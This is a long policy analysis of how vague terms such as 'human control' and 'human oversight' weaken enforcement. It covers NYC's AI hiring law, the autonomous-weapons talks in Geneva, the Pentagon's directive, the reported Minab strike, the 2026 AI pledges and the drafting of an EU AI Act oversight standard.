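In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), by the compliance site RiskTemplate.

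The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of them. Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The department has also become more active overall. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), in The Chief, reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

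### How much the wording explains

Employers' answers are the most direct evidence that the loose term mattered. Of the 26 that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some employers said on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the 2023 rule. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply to it.

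However, the 26 replies cover only about 7% of the sample, and employers with a ready explanation may have been more willing to answer. Some of the 23 may have used no hiring tools.

The Comptroller's review is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than of a vague definition. Both teams used the same definition, so its vagueness alone cannot explain why the Comptroller's team found 17 potential problems and the department's team found only one. The Comptroller's team may have read the definition more strictly, and potential problems are not proven violations. But the gap suggests that the department missed much that a more thorough inspector could have noticed.

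Enforcement relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. Rejected candidates rarely know that an employer used an automated tool, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. The low chance of being caught probably weakened the deterrent more than the size of the fines did. If the city penalised one offender in a hundred, the expected cost of even the maximum would be only about $5,500 a year.

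Publishing an audit can also be risky, because a ratio below 0.8 could help federal officials or a rejected candidate sue, and the law offers no protection against that. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several audit firms said clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients accepted that the law applied to them, so a tighter definition would not have changed their behaviour.

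Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fines. This may be true of a large private lawsuit. But they cite a federal settlement of $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and that amount is less than their figure for the maximum yearly fine.

Cost and missing data probably played a part too. PYMNTS reports that many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, which an auditor needs to calculate the ratios. The 2023 rule allows test data when an employer has too little of its own, so missing data makes an audit harder but does not fully excuse an employer from it.

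Nobody has the data to say how much each cause contributed. Better enforcement would probably catch employers that admit to using a covered tool but publish nothing. It would help less with employers that say their recruiters give the score only modest weight, because an inspector would still have to disprove a claim about what the recruiters were thinking.

### Other ways to draw the line

Wright and colleagues would make the scope depend on the tool's purpose. The law would cover any system that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could check this by looking at the software, and employers could no longer avoid the law by adding a nominal reviewer. But employers who barely look at the scores would also have to pay for audits.

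The same incentive exists under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" is even easier to avoid than New York's wording, since any human involvement might be enough. European data protection authorities therefore said in guidance finalised in 2018 that a company cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must provide more than a "token gesture". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank's refusal of a loan. SCHUFA argued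 that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore still fall under the rule when a bank employee signs the refusal. But "draws strongly" is also an open term, and a court applying it must work out how much the score influenced the person who made the final decision.

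## "Human control" in weapons rules and the political pledges of 2026

Campaigners put the word "meaningful" in front of "human control" to rule out cases where a soldier approves every target a computer suggests, much like a bank employee who signs whatever a credit score implies. Thirteen years later, governments still have no agreed test for when control is meaningful. In 2026, several of them also began making promises about human control of AI in general, in equally vague terms.

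### From a British promise to a campaign slogan

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that weapons would "always" be under human control. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a minister repeating this in June and adding that some defensive systems could already run automatically once a person had set their parameters. "Human control" therefore covered both deciding on each shot and configuring a machine that then fires by itself.

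Article 36 is a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group argued that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines*, its director, Thomas Nash, welcomed the British promise but said Britain risked "sleepwalking" into accepting fully autonomous weapons unless the government explained what it meant. Article 36 (2015) added that control had to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

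That rules out the worst case but doesn't specify how much more control is enough. As the phrase spread, people also dropped the words "over individual attacks", and it lost part of its meaning. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that people used it to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over each attack. A commander who can recall a drone at any time has some control over the weapon. But if the drone picks and attacks three targets before the commander learns of them, the commander had no control over those attacks.

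### What an inspector could check in the Geneva drafts

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 an expert group chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked on a "rolling text", a draft that he kept revising.

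The drafts replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such control. Britain had already adopted similar wording, "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners said in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* that this wording lacked detail.

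A year later, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, no longer contained the prohibition. It called context-appropriate control "needed" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it. An inspector could check a fair amount of what some of these measures require.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What an inspector could check | What stays open |
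|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing legal obligations | Who was in command, and a record of the assessment | How thorough the assessment must be |
| Effects that commanders can "adequately" anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | The limits set for each mission | How tight the limits must be |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without a person | Software tests that try to produce such a change | Which changes are significant |
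| Deactivation "in a timely manner", or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | The time from command to shutdown | How many seconds are acceptable |
| A defined perimeter, and only military targets | Whether the weapon stays inside the boundary | How reliably it must recognise a military target |

The limits in the second row are the most useful idea in the draft, because they concern things an inspector can count or measure. But the draft didn't say what the limits should be. One state could let a drone attack one tank within two square kilometres during the next 20 minutes. Another could let 50 drones attack any military vehicle in 500 square kilometres over a week. Both would have limited the targets, duration, area and number of attacks. An inspector who thought the second mission too loose would have to base the objection on the word "adequately".

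The draft also called for realistic testing, training and measures against automation bias "as much as possible". It gave no method for measuring that bias and set no acceptable limit for it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not make clear that a weapon without human control should be illegal, and was less concerned with which phrase the states chose.

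### The text adopted in September 2026

By July the draft also required a weapon's functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross valued the specific measures on human control and urged states to keep "the current level of detail". It wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Otherwise, a weapon that relies on day-old information could hit a bus that carried soldiers yesterday but now carries civilians.

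In the last week, the talks largely moved in the opposite direction. On 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties they already had. Another change replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that they can understand it, because actual understanding is "difficult to ensure". This makes the requirement weaker but easier to check, since an assessor can more easily judge whether a manual is clear than whether an operator has understood it.

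More text was removed before the group adopted its report the next day. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats led the removal of the words "predictable and reliable", provisions on ethics, and a requirement for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and neither government responded to it. Austria complained publicly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

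The adopted report still requires "control and human judgment". Its agreed description of the weapons it covers is systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair recorded that this depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. An army therefore cannot take a weapon out of scope just by assigning someone to watch it, which avoids a gap like the one in New York's hiring law. The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets, such as a formation that an officer has identified, from a category of targets. A weapon that an officer tells to find and attack tanks still counts as autonomous, because it selects which tanks to attack.

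In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), international lawyer Aurel Sari raises a different problem. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the part that finds a target and the part that attacks it can change from one strike to the next. Read literally, the description of a lethal autonomous weapon system could include any sensor that could contribute, and it would not always be clear in advance which combination was the weapon that lawyers had to review.

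The report is not binding, and each state would review its own weapons. Campaigners therefore put their hopes in the treaty's review conference in November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that states agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

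### Should states define control first?

Some delegations objected that terms in the paragraph on predictability had no agreed meaning in the laws of war, and they wanted shared definitions before they accepted new duties. This is a reasonable concern for a state that expects to obey a treaty, because without them it cannot work out which of its weapons it would have to give up. Austria also wants legal clarity, but by negotiating a treaty. It fears that "a myriad of national approaches" would otherwise undermine the law.

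Russia prefers to leave the meaning of "human control" open. It told other governments in September, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control matters but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". A ship's defences may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve every shot. The same requirement might be sensible for a drone over a city, so one level of control cannot suit both.

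But this is an argument for setting different criteria for different situations. English fire rules do this for doors, specifying how many minutes of fire resistance a door needs in each position. States could classify weapons by target, surroundings and available time, and set a minimum requirement for each class. If a rule requires only "context-appropriate" control and defines no classes, each state is left to decide after the event what the context required.

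A third view is that vagueness kept the talks going. The chair attributed the September agreement to wording that could bring "different approaches together", and Portugal pointed out that states could be more flexible because they were not writing a treaty. The states produced a common text after 12 years, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations despite its omissions.

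The vague wording let governments agree to the words while rejecting what others took them to mean. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. The disagreement returned in November, when states had to decide whether the words should be binding. Vague wording probably helped keep Russia and the United States in the talks, but it has not yet brought them closer to accepting a duty that an inspector could enforce.

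### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon has used its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", since it issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. Both the original directive and its January 2023 revision require designers to let commanders and operators exercise this judgment, but neither defines "appropriate". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called it a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

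The same paper explained why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control". An operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by reflexively approving each strike the weapon recommended. Nearly the same worry led Article 36 to ask for "meaningful" control.

Although its central phrase is open, the directive includes several requirements that an auditor could check:

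- **Approvals.** Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers must examine the weapon at both stages.
- **Testing.** Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- **Limits on an attack.** The weapon must finish within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator.
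- **Controls.** Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need these approvals, and neither do supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals for urgent military need.

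The directive has a clearer process than the Geneva text and names the people responsible for it, but it has no more criteria. It sets no success rate for the tests, no minimum time for an operator to consider a target and no maximum number of targets per operator. The people who authorise an attack must use "appropriate care", which leaves the commander to decide how much care that is. The main requirement is also about design, so a weapon that allows an operator to exercise judgement can pass every review even if the operator exercises none on a busy night. Since the Pentagon does all the reviewing, outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are.

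According to Yu, the Washington Post noticed that clauses removed in Geneva resembled parts of the 2023 directive. A government can follow a rule at home and refuse it in a treaty without contradiction, because it can change its own rule whenever it likes. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September.

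### The strikes on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed that a promise of human control settles little once something has gone wrong. The US military was using Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that uses AI to help find and prioritise targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

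US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so these accounts are unconfirmed, and the officials may want to shift blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

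It is possible that a person made the final decision, the software worked as designed, and the military still relied on it too much. "A human makes the final decision" describes who had authority, which was also the one condition the 737 MAX fully met. It does not establish whether that person could have noticed that the target was a school.

The pace of the strikes does not answer this either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If each needed ten minutes of a reviewer's time, the total would be about 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in eight-hour shifts, with seven on duty at any time. Planners may also have examined many targets before the war. To judge the review, an investigator would need at least these facts:

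- how long the reviewer spent on this target
- what the reviewer saw, and how old it was
- whether any warning reached the reviewer
- how often reviewers rejected targets that the system suggested.

The age of the information may matter most. If the database still listed the school as a military building, a reviewer who checked the target against the same database would have repeated the mistake. The FAA would not count two computers with a shared power supply as independent, and the same reasoning applies to a person and a machine that rely on the same data. More time for review would have helped only if the reviewer also had a recent image or other independent evidence.

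The Geneva text probably would not have covered Maven if people approved every strike and Maven could not launch one itself. On Sari's literal reading, Maven might count as part of a weapon system when an autonomous weapon acted on its output. According to the Washington Post, the clauses diplomats removed included the one on human review of targets selected by AI, which is the most relevant to the reports about Minab.

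### The pledges of autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

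These are different commitments. Being "involved" could mean only receiving a report, and unqualified "AI" includes systems such as spam filters that nobody wants humans to supervise. In November 2024, the White House said that President Biden and President Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That pledge covered a specific decision, but it also lacked any means of verification.

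On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That may make it easier for other governments to join, but it also delays when Britain would have to define its terms.

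The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has the firmest dates. It covers AI generally because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?...* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

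| Step | US and Chinese statements | Burnham's call | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the term | Missing | Missing | Awaits the standards |
| Sort situations into classes | Bessent singles out military decisions | Missing | Awaits the standards |
| Set a criterion | Missing | Missing | Awaits the standards |
| Name the accepted evidence | Missing | Disclosure of risks and incidents, as a topic for the compact | Awaits the standards |
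| Have someone independent check | Missing | Independent checks, as a topic for the compact | Outside auditors, hired by the companies |

The accord's steps come in an unusual order, since the auditors are due a month before the standards. Until the standards arrive, an auditor can describe a company's controls but has no agreed basis for failing them. The month's gap will do little harm if the standards set criteria that the controls must meet. If they only require each company to have controls, each company will set its own pass mark, as under the European draft on risk management. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, so the value of the audits will depend on what the auditors may see and publish.

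### A threshold based on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development, which bears on Burnham's worry about systems that improve themselves. The threshold is met if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on observed effects of current models.

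There is good reason to include expectations, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for a measured speed-up may start too late. Anthropic also deserves credit for using the expectation to place itself over the threshold, when a company that wanted to avoid extra duties would have done the opposite.

However, an expectation is harder to audit than a measurement. Two assessors with the same records can compare past rates of progress, but they may reasonably disagree about models that do not exist yet. Another company with the same policy could look at similar evidence and say it expected no such speed-up, and an assessor would find that very difficult to contradict.

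Anthropic did let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its progress. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* five days before the filing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. In a separate review, METR said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up too. Other readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

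## How Europe is writing a standard for human oversight of AI

The European Union made human oversight of AI a legal duty in 2024, two years before the political pledges of autumn 2026. Article 14 of its AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. A system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or border control, or if the safety of certain regulated products depends on it. Most of Article 14 is open to interpretation, and a European committee is trying to turn it into requirements an auditor could check.

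### What Article 14 requires

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission listed "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In 2021 the Commission proposed making human oversight a legal duty under the AI Act. The duty falls mainly on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

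The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, with some suggestions for what an inspector could check.

| Paragraph | Requirement, in short | Open words | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can oversee the system while it is in use | "effectively overseen" | Whether overseers have an interface for this |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse | "minimise", "reasonably foreseeable" | Whether the provider has listed likely misuses and remaining risks |
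| 3 | The provider builds in suitable measures or specifies them for the deployer | "commensurate", "technically feasible" | Whether each measure has someone responsible for it |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's limits and monitor it | "properly understand", "duly monitor" | Whether the instructions state the known limits |
| 4(b) | Overseers can keep automation bias in mind | "remain aware" | Whether they receive a warning or training |
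| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output | "correctly interpret" | Whether typical users read sample outputs correctly |
| 4(d) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Hardly any | Whether each of these works |
| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system | "safe state" | Whether the stop function works, and how fast |
| 5 | Two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | "necessary competence, training and authority" | Whether records show two confirmations before the action |

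The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five points in paragraph 4, including the stop function, so a stop function may not be required for every system. A provider could argue that a system which only ranks job applications needs no stop button, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking. That may be sensible, but two assessors could disagree about it. Someone also has to decide what a safe state is for each system, since halting a conveyor belt is usually safe but halting a ventilator could kill the patient.

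Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. The provider must ensure that they "are enabled" to understand the system, but not that they actually understand it, much as in the Geneva weapons text of September 2026. Similarly, overseers need only be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, even if overseers then accept nearly every wrong output. An assessor could reply that nobody is "effectively" overseeing such a system, but "effectively" is also open to interpretation.

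Paragraph 5 has the clearest criterion. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border authorities are among the most likely users.

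An inspector can count the confirmations but may not be able to tell whether they were independent. According to the Act's recital on this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's operator. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. Together they will confirm one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees. Reviewers who work separately may still be fooled by the same lookalike, so the real rate would probably be somewhere in between.

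### When the duty applies

Providers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The legislators' reasons included late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

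The regulation left the wording of Article 14 alone, but it changed or clarified which systems have to meet it:

- If a provider puts a model on the market before the deadline, it can go on selling new units without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
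- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection. Requirements such as Article 14 may then be limited for those products.
- Machinery now falls under its own safety law instead. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The regulation also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. An auditor therefore cannot use the literacy duty to set a minimum level of AI knowledge for overseers, although Article 26 still requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

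Some manufacturers have a reason to want a standard on oversight soon. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a standard or specification for human oversight, it would have to use another procedure, which may involve an outside assessor.

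### From a combined draft to prEN 18229-3

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already included human oversight. The Commission made its formal request in 2023, before the Act became law, and amended the request in 2025.

JTC 21 first combined logging, transparency and human oversight in one draft European standard, prEN 18229-1. The comment period on an early version closed on 12 November 2024, according to the Serbian standards body, ISS. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts for the Act, and the European Commission reported problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

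The European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter on the committee's work, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), reports that a revised version of the standard circulated in December 2025. Members had until 4 January to ask the working group to reconsider its answers to their comments. The group reviewed these requests at two meetings that week, then sent the text to the Commission.

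After that, the committee split the draft in stages. In March 2026 ISS listed a new Part 3 that still covered transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed human oversight as a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. Older documents that cite Part 1 for human oversight, such as VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), refer to the combined draft.

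DIN, Germany's standards body, published the new draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result yet.

The draft may not pass public enquiry the first time. A related draft on quality management has already been through one, and ETUC reports that it failed because too few countries voted in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. The working group planned to settle the 1,288 comments on that draft at a five-day meeting in March. By July, less than six months after the enquiry closed, Luxembourg listed the standard as published. A failed enquiry therefore need not cause a long delay, though some of the speed may have come from pressure to meet the August 2026 deadline.

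CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft of the new Part 1 on logging, has a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If Part 3 came out at the same time, Annex III providers would have about six months before the duties applied. The Commission would need some of that time to review and cite the standard.

### What the contents list shows

DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the committee chose to cover, but not how strict the requirements are. The right-hand column of the table lists what each clause would have to specify before an auditor could reach a verdict.

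| Heading in the draft | What the text would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | When the clock starts, and whether the provider must measure how fast people respond |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Who decides that a person is too slow, and what protects people instead |
| Overload and conflict | How many cases or alerts one overseer can handle |
| Limitations on residual risk | Whether there is an actual limit, and who sets it |
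| Testing for automation bias | Who takes the test, what they do and what result is a pass |
| Disregard, override, reverse | Which functions each system needs, and how quickly they must work |
| Safe state transition | What counts as safe for each kind of system |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Whether the second reviewer can see the first one's answer |

The heading on infeasibility covers a problem that Article 14 does not address directly. An AI system that protects an electricity grid may have to act within milliseconds, too fast for an overseer to approve or stop the action. If a provider could simply declare intervention infeasible, the exception could become a loophole, like the nominal reviewer in New York's hiring law. An auditor would need a criterion for infeasibility, such as whether the time available is shorter than people's measured response times.

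The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. In ordinary usage, retrospective review means checking outputs afterwards, alert-triggered intervention means acting when a warning appears, and continuous monitoring means watching the system throughout. Each suits a different kind of harm. Reviewing decisions a day later may be enough for a benefit payment that an official can restore, but not for a robot arm moving towards a worker. Alerts demand less attention, but they miss errors they were not designed to detect. Continuous monitoring covers more in principle, but people find it hard to stay alert when little happens. A standard that specified which category to use in which situation would be sorting situations into classes, the second of the five steps that made the fire door auditable.

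The functions also differ in how much they can achieve. If a system recommends stopping someone's benefits, an official can disregard the recommendation and decide without it, or override it with a different decision. Reversing it means undoing a decision that has already taken effect. The official can repay the missing money but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A test that only checked whether a "reverse" button worked would not show how much of the harm it could undo.

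The contents list in DIN shows the clause on automation bias and the next clause both starting on page 21, so everything on awareness and testing fits on less than one page. The clause on biometric identification runs over three pages. A short clause can still set a strict pass mark in one sentence, but it leaves little room to describe a test method. Any method would also be a compromise. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast simple checklists that may not work with experiments that take a lot of resources.

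The CEN logging draft comes from the same working group and gives some idea of how the group writes requirements. The provider must choose a level of traceability "appropriate to its intended purpose", which is an open term. The provider must then answer set questions about each hazardous situation, such as whether the harm would be irreversible. The answers determine which extra requirements apply, such as how long to keep logs. These questions are useful for narrowing the term because an auditor can challenge a wrong answer. The same approach could work for human oversight, but the logging draft does not show whether the group used it there.

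The Commission will review the finished standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the design and properties of the product, not a company's "competence or resources". This last condition is a problem for human oversight, which depends heavily on the competence of the people doing it. The draft has a heading on the competency of biometric reviewers, and Article 14 requires those reviewers to be competent. The committee can write requirements for training material, which the provider supplies, but a requirement for the deployer to employ capable overseers would fit the checklist less well.

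The draft's scope creates a similar limit. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI. The overseers usually work for a different organisation. A provider could specify one overseer for every ten screens, pass its audit and sell the system to a hospital that assigns one nurse to forty. The provider's audit would not reveal this.

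### What providers can use in the meantime

ISO and IEC began work on their own document, ISO/IEC 42105, in August 2023, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The ISO/IEC document was out for ballot until February 2026, and Luxembourg still listed it as under development in July. Providers anywhere could use it to plan oversight, but it is only guidance, so it could not give them a presumption of conformity.

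An international standard may contain requirements and still not suit the Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a basis for meeting the Act's quality-management duty because the standard and the Act have different overall objectives and use "risk" in different senses.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, covers a narrower subject, the controllability of automated AI systems. It deals with observing a system's state and transferring control of it to a person or another system. This is relevant to the stop and override functions in Article 14, but less so to whether an overseer will realise when to use them.

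Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has also published a *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which offers practical recommendations for use until the harmonised standards are ready. The agency planned to update it once the EU had adopted the changes to the Act. A provider that follows the guideline learns how one national supervisor interprets the law, but gets no legal presumption of conformity and no assurance that other countries' supervisors will agree.

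The Commission must also write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and on the deployer's duties in Article 26. The guidelines could connect the design of oversight with the people who carry it out, which a standard for providers can only partly do.

### Who should settle questions of rights?

Some criteria in an oversight standard would be decisions about people's rights. Suppose the standard limited how often overseers could approve a wrong output. For a system used in asylum cases, a looser limit would mean more people wrongly lost their claims. Critics object to leaving such decisions to private standards committees whose work is largely confidential.

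In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts drafting AI standards, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committees' minutes and working documents. It argued that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies", and that two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice meant the drafting should be open. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in public access to several of them.

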